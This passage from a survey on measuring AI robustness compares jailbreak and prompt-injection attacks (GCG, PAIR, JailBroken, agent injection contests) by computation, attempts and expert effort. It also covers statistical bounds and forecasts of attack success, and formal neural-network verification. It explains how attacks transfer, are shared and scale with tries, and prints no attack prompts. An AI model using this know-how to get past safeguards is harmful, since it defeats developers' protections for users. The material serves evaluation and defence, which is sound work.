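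Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine asking two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first try, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. A test that allows ten tries gives both models an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

Counting tries only partly solves the problem, because some tries take far more effort than others. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, DeepInception and GCG each got one final answer per request from the open model Vicuna, with almost equal ASRs of 32% and 34%. DeepInception puts the request into a ready-made template, whereas GCG first ran a 250-step search with 512 candidates per step, or 128,000 candidates per request.

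Attacks on agents differ in the same way. Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with PIMiner, a program that builds a library of attack strategies in advance. On the first attempt, PIMiner broke 31.9% of AgentDojo scenarios, while AutoPI's fixed starting attack broke 10.4%. But each PIMiner attempt took about 14 seconds of GPU time, compared with 0.6 seconds for AutoPI. With equal computation, AutoPI's rewriting strategy broke 68.2% of scenarios and PIMiner broke 57.3%.

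### Measuring effort in computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens. The team adds up the operations used by the target model, the judge and any model that writes attacks. Each attack runs for up to ten steps and stops at the first success. The team then plots the share of goals reached against the average number of operations per goal.

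They tested ten open models on 200 HarmBench requests, with ten repetitions. At each step, JailBroken randomly picks one of eight ready-made ways to disguise the request. PAIR uses a second model to refine the prompt, and GCG uses the target model's gradients to search for a string. The table shows the average computation each attack had used per goal, in trillions of operations, by the time it had succeeded on half the goals. The last column shows JailBroken's attack success rate (ASR) after ten steps.

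| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken | JailBroken ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 94% |
| Tulu 3, after supervised training | not reached | not reached | 52.4 | 50% |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 | 83% |

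JailBroken takes the least effort of the three attacks on every model, so its effort is the closest to the work factor. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. That training increased the effort needed for PAIR by 43% but for JailBroken by only 16%, and it made the model easier to break with GCG. The team thinks this is because SafeRL's training used attacks in natural language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in that training.

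Breaking the final version of Tulu 3 with JailBroken takes half as much computation as breaking the version after supervised training. The ordinary attack success rate (ASR) also shows this loss of robustness, rising from 50% to 90%. Measuring computation adds more information when the ASRs are nearly equal. For example, JailBroken needed 2.8 times as much computation against the larger of two Qwen2.5 models as against the smaller, although its ASR was only slightly lower, at 94% compared with 99%.

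The compute GCG needed rose 20-fold between the same two models, and the team concludes that size protects much better against attacks that need a lot of compute than against those that need little. Some of this difference comes from how the compute is counted. GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times per step, so each step takes far more compute on a larger model even if that model is no harder to break. JailBroken runs the target once per step, and its judge uses about the same amount of compute whatever the target. Ten answers from the smallest Qwen2.5 would take at most 3.2 trillion operations, so most of the 8.2 trillion in the table must have gone to the judge, which a human attacker could replace by reading the answers.

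The average over all requests can also hide a kind of harm that takes little computation to elicit. Breaking SafeRL with JailBroken took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

All these attacks take very little computation compared with breaking encryption. Ten steps of GCG on all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. The other two attacks took less than 20 seconds per request. A developer can use such figures to compare training methods, but having to spend so little effort would deter almost no attackers.

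The entries marked "not reached" also need care, because GCG ran for only ten steps here and normally runs for hundreds. Ehghaghi and colleagues used no attacks adapted to a particular defence, and they acknowledge that the automated judge makes errors. When they repeated the tests on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the models ranked in nearly the same order.

### When two curves cross

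Testers who choose a single budget may also be choosing which system looks safer. Suppose that model A has a 10% chance of giving in on each try, whatever the request. Model B always gives in to 30% of requests and never to the others. After *k* tries, the share of requests that have succeeded is

1 − 0.9ᵏ for model A, and 30% for model B.

Model A's share is 10% after one try, 27% after three, 34% after four and 65% after ten. Model A looks safer than model B in any test with up to three tries, but less safe in any longer test.

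Ehghaghi and colleagues found such a crossing when they attacked Qwen3-4B and SafeRL with PAIR. At small budgets, Qwen3-4B resisted better. But PAIR needed 31.3 trillion operations to succeed on half the goals against Qwen3-4B and 44.8 trillion against SafeRL, so the curves must cross before 31.3 trillion. After ten steps, the ASR was 98% on Qwen3-4B and 75% on SafeRL. SafeRL is therefore the better choice against an attacker using PAIR, unless the attacker gives up early.

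The shape of a curve is informative even for one model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100 on a Gray Swan benchmark. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the ASR would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured ASR rises more slowly, probably because some of the attacker's goals are much harder to reach than others. Any statistical law for repeated attempts has to allow for this.

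### Counting human effort

Measuring effort by computation leaves out the time and skill of human attackers. The UK AI Security Institute has reported the hours its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any forbidden request. This measure suits jailbreaks because an attacker who has found a universal one can reuse it with almost no further effort. But the hours depend on who the experts are, what they know about the system and which tools they have.

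Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting attacks, put a price on the effort an attack takes. Anthropic includes a live bug bounty in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. If nobody claims a $20,000 reward, finding an attack may take at least $20,000 worth of work. But few skilled people may have looked, or someone may have found an attack and not reported it. An unclaimed reward is better evidence when the developer also publishes how many people took part and for how long.

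Public competitions provide larger numbers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gives the full results of the Gray Swan competition that CAISI summarised. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 and made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and left it out of its final reply to the user.

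The average hides large differences between models. Contestants succeeded about once every 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000) and about once every 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). They broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

An earlier competition had a similar overall success rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded, or about one in 29.

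These ratios are poor estimates of the work factor because they mix the effort of discovering an attack with the ease of reusing it. In the Gray Swan competition, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One contestant's template, with minimal changes, accounted for 63 of the successful attacks in the benchmark the organisers later compiled, and it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against some models also rose sharply partway through the competition, possibly because contestants had found a working strategy and kept reusing it.

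Prizes also affect the number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge in their competition. This gave contestants a reason to keep attacking a system they had already broken, so their later attempts are little evidence of how hard it was to break the first time.

Contestants in the Gray Swan competition could also read the conversation before writing the injection, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Most attackers would have to find out or guess both, so the competition probably understates the effort needed to attack a deployed agent.

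### What developers now report

Of the three leading American developers, Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on attack attempts. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave results by number of attempts, type of product and use of safeguards. Against an agent that operates a computer through its screen, the attack success rate without safeguards was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, compared with 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

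Later models did better. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its card. It also reported no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" and said it had temporarily widened the safety margin of its classifiers while it worked to reduce their false alarms. Some of the protection against jailbreaks may therefore come from classifier settings that also flag ordinary users' harmless requests.

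According to Damianakis and Psounis, the Opus 5.5 card again calls the threat model for the adaptive coding and computer-use tests deliberately permissive. For at least some tests, Anthropic thus tells readers how many attempts the attacker had, whether it adapted and what it knew.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon also gives an attempt budget and uses adaptive attackers. The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did worse against an attacker restricted to one technique than against a general one, come from this report. Publishing both results is good practice because the work factor depends on the stronger attacker. Google rewards its attacking program for finding new techniques rather than new wordings, but it doesn't publish a list of techniques or its coverage of them.

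OpenAI has built a comparable attacker, GPT-Red, which learns by attacking models that defend themselves. Damianakis and Psounis report that GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender, and that OpenAI requires it to keep using varied ones. GPT-Red's method is strong and adaptive, but the single score that OpenAI gave for GPT-5.5 in VentureBeat's comparison of developers came from known attacks and did not measure how attack success grows with effort.

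Even a detailed result can lose its context when others repeat it. The Decoder reports Opus 4.5's figures of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% as results on a Gray Swan benchmark, while VentureBeat reports the same figures as results in coding environments. VentureBeat adds that attacks on the model's computer use had a 0% success rate. A buyer would get a different idea of which products were at risk depending on which article they relied on.

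A budget should also specify which safeguards it applies to. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's two newest models, released in November, are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. The effort needed to get forbidden help in those fields could therefore be very different for the two.

### How far a measured cost can be trusted

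If a tester breaks a system for $500, the work factor (the cost of the cheapest attack) is at most about $500. If the tester spends $500 and fails, a better attacker might still succeed for $5. Testing therefore gives an upper limit on the work factor, and more testing can only lower that limit. The same is true of most ciphers, but cryptographers have studied the standard ones for decades, while AI developers change their models every few months.

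Sharing also lowers the cost. If an attack takes *F* to develop and *n* people use it, each of them pays on average

*F*/*n* + *c*/*p*,

where *c* is the cost of a try and *p* its chance of success. An expert who spends 40 hours at $100 an hour on a universal jailbreak has spent $4,000. If 10,000 people copy it, the development cost comes to 40 cents each. An expert-hours figure describes only the first attacker.

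When the organisers of the earlier competition replayed a selected set of the attacks, the share of harmful behaviours they could produce approached 100% for most models within ten queries. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the competition. In the Gray Swan competition, the 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. The organisers chose only attacks that had already worked, but an attacker would do the same.

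An attacker can also run the compute-heavy part of the search on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to develop attack strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, then tried them on Qwen3-8B, which is about 16 times larger. The success rate reached 15% of goals and then levelled off, so further search on the small model would probably have added little.

AI reduces the effort needed to search for attacks. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training Climbing the Hill, the reinforcement-learning attacker, would take about 78 hours on one graphics processor of the kind they used. The trained attacker broke 42.6% of AgentDojo scenarios on its first attempt. Nobody had to write those attacks, and the training time per attack falls as the attacker is used on more targets.

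Expert hours can lose their meaning for the same reason. In a biology exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's November card, teams had 16 hours to complete a task with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. This was not a security test, but attackers can use such models too. A figure like "forty expert hours" is useful only if it comes with a date and a list of the tools the experts used.

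After a test, a developer can also make attacks harder by watching for repeated attempts, closing the attacker's account and repairing the weakness, but most tests leave out this added effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers instead of seeking perfect robustness, and NIST, the US standards agency, also argues for raising attackers' costs. This is sensible for fraud or spam, because those attackers want a profit.

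The argument is much weaker when a single success could be catastrophic. An attacker who wants to cause mass harm may not care about profit, and a state can afford far more than a criminal. The developer then needs to know whether anyone with a large budget could succeed, and a measured cost of $10,000 mainly indicates that they could.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a single jailbreak technique prompted US export controls on the two models. Anthropic brought them back in July with a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". If as many as 1% of tries still worked and each try were independent, an attacker would have a 60% chance of succeeding within 90 tries, by Nguyen and colleagues' calculation. Whether 90 tries are a real obstacle depends on how soon Anthropic would notice them.

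## Can sampling bound or forecast failures that no test has produced?

A developer who finds no failures in a test may still want to know how many will occur once millions of people use the system. Sampling can provide a bound or a forecast. A bound is a limit that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed, and it requires no assumption about which inputs cause failures. A forecast extends a pattern found in a small sample. It can estimate the rates of much rarer failures than a bound can, but it will be wrong if the pattern doesn't continue.

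### Certificates for whole conversations

A statistical certificate is a bound for a stated distribution of inputs. The tester first writes a specification, which consists of a distribution *D* of prompts or conversations and a rule for what counts as a failure. The tester then draws *n* independent samples from *D*, runs the model on each, counts the failures and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for

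*p* = the probability that the model fails on an input drawn from *D*.

The interval depends on *n* and the number of failures, but not on how many inputs *D* contains, so fifty samples are as informative about ten billion possible conversations as about ten thousand.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, applied this idea to conversations with a method called C3LLM. They used 68 HarmBench scenarios, 40 on cybercrime and 28 on chemical and biological harm. For each scenario, language models wrote questions that were related to the harmful request but milder, and the team kept 100 of these questions. As a harmless analogy, if the forbidden target were a restaurant's secret sauce recipe, the questions might be about the chef, the sauce's history and similar sauces.

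The team then arranged each set of questions in a graph. They linked two questions if a standard measure of similarity in meaning put them between 0.4 and 0.8, which makes them related but not near-duplicates. A conversation is a sequence of five questions, and the team drew conversations in four ways:

- Random: any of the 100 questions may come next, and each has a 20% chance of a jailbreak in front of it.
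- Linked: each question must have a link to the one before.
- Linked with a harmful ending: the last question must also be close to the harmful target.
- Adaptive: the next question tends to be closer to the target if the model has just answered, and further away if it has refused.

For each scenario and each way of drawing conversations, the team ran 50 conversations with each of six models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o judged whether the model had given a catastrophic answer. The table shows the median lower and upper limits of the 95% intervals across the 40 cybercrime scenarios.

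| Model | Random | Linked | Harmful ending | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
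| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

Nova Premier did best, largely because its built-in filters often block risky content. Amazon, which makes Nova Premier, helped fund the study. A model with no failures in 50 conversations still gets an interval of 0% to 7.1%, so these certificates can separate bad models from better ones but can't show that any model is safe. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations per scenario without a failure.

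The lower limits are the more useful result, because an attacker who draws conversations from the same distribution can expect to succeed at least that often. Against DeepSeek-R1, that means succeeding in more than 70% of random conversations in the median cybercrime scenario, without searching for a good attack.

The upper limits don't carry over to other attackers. For gpt-oss-120b, the upper limit is 31.4% with random questions, but the lower limit is 31.8% with adaptive ones. Both sets of conversations use the same 100 questions, so an attacker who only chose their order more cleverly would exceed the first upper limit, at least in the median scenario. The limits also depend on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4's upper limit was 10.6% in all four columns for chemical and biological harm.

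Wang and colleagues also compared their bounds with two fixed tests, one that asked each question on its own and one that used prearranged sequences of five. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the certified lower limit was more than 5 percentage points above the single-question failure rate in 95 of 160 cases, but above the rate for fixed sequences in only 16. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from testing conversations instead of single questions, which a fixed benchmark could also do. The team found that models often refused a harmful question on its own but answered it among other questions, even unrelated ones.

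Conversation length is also part of the specification. In a check on one scenario, longer conversations generally raised the bounds for Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, so a bound for five questions doesn't apply to fifty. Another approach is to bound the probability of a safe answer at each turn and multiply these bounds together. If a model is at least 99% likely to answer safely at every turn, whatever came before, its probability of staying safe for *k* turns is at least 0.99ᵏ, which is 82% for 20 turns and 37% for 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping similar stages of a conversation and modelling how the safety margin changes between turns.

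### Earlier certificates for bias

C3LLM grew out of LLMCert-B, a method for certifying that a model treats demographic groups alike. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from pairs of prompts that differed only in a detail such as the gender of the person described. They put the same randomly drawn prefix before both prompts, and a program compared the two answers for bias. Each certificate used 50 prefixes and gave an interval for the probability of an unbiased pair of answers.

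The prefixes came from three distributions: random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks with some words changed, and a known jailbreak with noise added to its internal representation. On 250 prompts about gender and professions, the average interval for the jailbreak mixtures was 22–42% for Mistral 7B, 44–67% for GPT-3.5, 80–96% for GPT-4 and 92–100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

GPT-4 scored 99.9% unbiased on a fixed test with the main jailbreak, so the test missed most of the bias that altered versions brought out. A fixed test could also overstate bias. On a second set of prompts, about race, GPT-3.5 gave unbiased answers 56.7% of the time with the fixed jailbreak, but its average interval with the mixtures was 66–88%, because many of the alterations weakened the jailbreak.

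Random prefixes had little effect on most models. Chaudhary and colleagues note that this distribution gives some probability to every jailbreak of the chosen length, including undiscovered ones. That is correct but of little comfort, because a single string that always works would add almost nothing to the average failure rate. The team accordingly describes its specifications as covering average behaviour and not the worst case. (Randomized smoothing, by contrast, uses sampling to cover every small change to a given input.)

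Both methods bound the rate of failures that a judge flags. The bias detector for the gender prompts matched human judgments in 76% of cases, so its errors could easily exceed the 7-point width of the best intervals. It also counted refusals as unbiased, so a model could get a nearly perfect certificate by refusing to answer.

The distribution has to be specified precisely enough for someone else to sample from it. For example, one specification in *Lumos* (2025) for three-question conversations states where the first question comes from, which questions may follow it, and how much of the conversation the model sees each time.

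### Forecasting the effect of more tries

A certificate can't put the failure rate much below 3/*n*. To go further, a forecaster needs an assumption about how success probabilities vary. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied an attacker who repeats an attack up to *N* times on each harmful request. They assume that each request has a fixed probability *θ* of succeeding per try, and that *θ* varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, whose density is

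*θ*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *θ*)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(*a*, *b*),

where B(*a*, *b*) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The smaller *a* is, the more requests have a success probability close to zero.

A request with success probability *θ* is still unbroken after *N* independent tries with probability (1 − *θ*)ᴺ. Multiplying by the density adds *N* to the exponent of (1 − *θ*), so the average over all requests is

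share unbroken = B(*a*, *b* + *N*) / B(*a*, *b*) = [Γ(*a* + *b*) / Γ(*b*)] × [Γ(*b* + *N*) / Γ(*a* + *b* + *N*)],

where Γ is the factorial function extended to fractions. For large *N*, the last ratio is close to *N*⁻ᵃ, so the share unbroken falls roughly as *N*⁻ᵃ. The reason is that the requests still unbroken after *N* tries are mostly those with *θ* below about 1/*N*, and near zero the share of such requests is proportional to (1/*N*)ᵃ.

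Suppose *a* is 0.5 and 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries. Each tenfold increase in tries divides the unbroken share by the square root of ten, so the forecast is 6.3% after 1,000 tries and 2% after 10,000. If every request were equally hard, the share would fall to one in ten million after 1,000 tries. The forecast is higher because a small group of requests is very resistant.

Feng and colleagues make a forecast by trying each request *n* times, estimating *a* from the numbers of successes, and extending the curve from the share of requests still unbroken after *n* tries. They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the attack success rate (ASR) after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

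A simpler method had an average error of 12.04 points. It treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability of success, so it assumes a request that never succeeded in 100 tries never will. For example, randomly changing letters broke 92.6% of requests on GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 tries, according to HarmBench's judge. The simpler method predicted 77.2%, and Feng and colleagues predicted 89.4%.

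The small average error is partly a result of measuring near 100%, where there is little room to be wrong. In one case, the true ASR was 98.66% and the prediction 96.37%, which overstates the number of surviving requests by a factor of 2.7. The prediction was too low in nine of the 12 cases, so the errors mostly made the models look safer. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted values belong to one set of requests, attack, model and judge. (They write at one point that risk grows quickly when *a* is small, but by their own formula it grows slowly.)

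### Does the pattern continue?

Researchers disagree about whether the unbroken share keeps falling as a power of *N*. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, published by Harvard's Kempner Institute, derive a more general law:

share unbroken ≈ *C* × *N*^(−*ν*) × e^(−*μN*).

The value of *μ* depends on the most resistant requests. If some requests have a success probability arbitrarily close to zero, *μ* is zero and only the power of *N* remains. If even the most resistant request has, for example, a 1% chance of succeeding per try, the last factor is 0.99ᴺ, which is about 0.00004 after 1,000 tries. The ASR then approaches 100% exponentially instead of polynomially. The derivation assumes that the distribution of success probabilities has a particular shape near its minimum.

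In their experiments, attack success grew polynomially when the attacker only repeated the request. Adding a GCG string made it grow exponentially on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, but growth stayed close to polynomial on a stronger model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5. A forecast based on a power of *N* could therefore be far too optimistic when a strong attack is used on a weak model.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) questions both laws. Biroli attacked small open models with up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 400 requests. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred, rather than settling at a fixed value. The curve eventually became exponential, but Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. Any finite set contains a hardest request, and once the attack has succeeded on all the others, the curve tracks only the chance that it has still failed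 on this one. This change came later with larger subsets of the requests, as expected if this explanation is right.

Biroli's alternative has five fitted values and an exponent that rises slowly with *N*. Fitted on up to 100 altered copies, it predicted the share unbroken at larger numbers to within a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta law was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. A rising exponent would also explain why Feng and colleagues' predictions were mostly too low. These results come from one main attack on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so they are stronger evidence against a universal law than for Biroli's alternative. Halder and colleagues' derivation still holds whenever its assumption does.

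The judges in the same experiments made errors that affect every forecast or certificate of a near-zero failure rate. One judge flagged 4.4% of the answers as unsafe, while HarmBench's judge flagged only 0.3% of them. In a blind check of 500 answers from one model, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. They also found harm in 3% of the answers that both judges had passed, with a 95% interval of 1% to 9%. Since both judges passed about 95% of all answers, they probably missed more harmful answers than they caught. Biroli's law fitted either judge's labels well, but a forecast that closely matches a judge's verdicts can still be a poor estimate of actual harm.

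### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Repeated tries on a fixed list can produce rare failures. So can the huge variety of queries a deployed model receives, a few of which may be far more dangerous than anything in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, forecasts how dangerous the worst of these queries will be.

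Their method uses the probability that a query produces the harmful behaviour, which can be measured even when it is tiny. A test that records only success or failure treats a query with a one-in-a-million chance of success the same as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The team ranks the queries by this probability. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the most extreme queries follow

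−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*c*),

where *C* and *c* are constants. The team fits them to the ten highest probabilities in the sample and extends the line.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a success probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a success probability above 10⁻⁴. None of these queries would be likely to succeed even once in testing. But the tenfold increase from 100 to 1,000 queries shrank the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the highest success probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, about 1.7% among 100,000, and about 6.5% among a million.

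Jones and colleagues tested the method with model-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the ten most dangerous.

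These results mostly concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method can also add up many small risks. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

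This kind of forecast depends on the sample containing less dangerous queries that are related to the dangerous ones. If the only dangerous query is a secret password that unlocks the model, the sampled probabilities will almost certainly all be zero, leaving no trend to extend. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. They note that searching directly for attacks, by contrast, can find failures too rare to matter in practice or miss common ones by covering the wrong queries.

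### Ordinary use at large scale

The assumptions are most reasonable for ordinary users, who aren't searching for failures and whose past behaviour is a fair guide to their future behaviour. A developer can sample real conversations from a trial release or earlier use instead of inventing a distribution. If 30,000 independently sampled conversations contain no failures, the failure rate is at most 0.01% at 95% confidence. A service with ten million conversations a day could still have 1,000 failures daily, which may be acceptable for rude replies but not for instructions that could kill people. For failures that serious, the developer could measure probabilities in the sample and use them to forecast the worst cases, but should treat the forecast as a rough estimate.

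Conversations from one user tend to resemble each other, so 30,000 conversations from 500 people would support a much weaker bound on the failure rate than 30,000 independent conversations. The sample also goes out of date when the developer changes the model or users find new uses for it.

Real traffic includes some attackers, and the bound covers them only while they behave as they did during sampling. If someone publishes a new jailbreak, thousands of people may be using it the next day. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest success probabilities while a system is in use, which could reveal such a change soon after it begins but could not predict it.

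## Can a model be proved to resist every input in a defined set?

A bound from sampling always leaves room for a rare bad input that nobody drew. A proof can rule out such inputs, provided someone first defines the set it covers. A model has certified robustness at an input *x* if a proof shows that its output keeps a stated property throughout a set *S*(*x*) around *x*:

for every *x*′ in *S*(*x*), the output *f*(*x*′) has the property.

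For an image classifier, *S*(*x*) might contain every version of a photo in which no pixel changes by more than 1%, and the property might be that the label stays the same. For a text filter, *S*(*x*) might contain every version of a message with up to three words replaced. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the property is proved to hold throughout *S*(*x*). The proof rules out successful attacks within that set but doesn't cover inputs outside it.

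### Bounds on a tiny network

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two neurons that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), and output *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

The network answers "safe" when *y* is positive. At the input (1, 1), *y* is 2. Suppose an attacker can change *x*₁ and *x*₂ by up to 0.4 each, so that both lie between 0.6 and 1.4. Then *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 1.2 and 2.8, and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.8 and 0.8. So *h*₁ is at least 1.2, *h*₂ is at most 0.8, and *y* is at least 0.4. These few additions and subtractions prove that the answer stays "safe" for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

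If the attacker can change each input by 0.6, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.8 for *h*₁, a maximum of 1.2 for *h*₂ and a minimum of −0.4 for *y*. This does not prove that the answer stays the same, even though no input in the range changes it. The bound combines the smallest *h*₁, which needs *x*₁ to be 0.4, with the largest *h*₂, which needs *x*₁ to be 1.6, and *x*₁ cannot be both at once. Interval bounds are sound, meaning that they never prove a false claim, but this example shows that they are incomplete, meaning that they can fail to prove a true one.

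Linear bounds lose less information because they track how each neuron depends on the inputs. Over this range, *h*₂ never exceeds the line 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.6. Substituting the line for *h*₂ gives *y* ≥ 0.5*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂ − 0.6, which is at least 0.2, so linear bounds do prove the claim.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If *x*₁ is at most *x*₂, then *h*₂ is zero and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 0.8. If *x*₁ is larger, then *y* = 2*x*₂, which is also at least 0.8. Branch-and-bound verification combines the two ideas by computing bounds, splitting the problem wherever they are too loose to give an answer, and dropping each branch once its bounds are tight enough.

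Every neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so 20 such neurons give about a million cases and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025, *Towards Robust LLMs*). Memory is another limit, because standard tools have to hold the network's weights and all the coefficients of the linear bounds on one graphics processor (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). Their paper, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapts techniques for spreading the work over several processors.

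### What verification tools can handle

Developers of verification tools compare them every year in a contest called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. Its results on five of the benchmarks were:

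| Network and input | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ResNets, small photos | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, large photos | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, small photos | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| safeNLP, encoded sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu problems once took up to several days each, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within the limit of about two minutes per problem. Calculating what share of the inputs would break a property is much harder than finding out whether any would. Levy and colleagues found that an exact method for calculating this share failed to finish within 24 hours on ACAS Xu networks.

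A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every problem on VGG16 but only 62% of those on transformers, the kind of network behind language models. These transformers had only two or three layers and were less than a thousandth of VGG16's size. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the benchmark's designers removed the easy transformer problems, while some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel. But transformers are still harder to verify in one way, because their attention mechanism uses exponentials and division. These operations are outside linear arithmetic, as *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) notes, so splitting on neurons no longer gives exact cases.

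Training a network to be easy to certify also lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, one network labelled 83.5% of photos correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% against changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. A wider network trained for the smaller changes had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, but certification timed out after 1,000 seconds on 14.3% of cases, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%.

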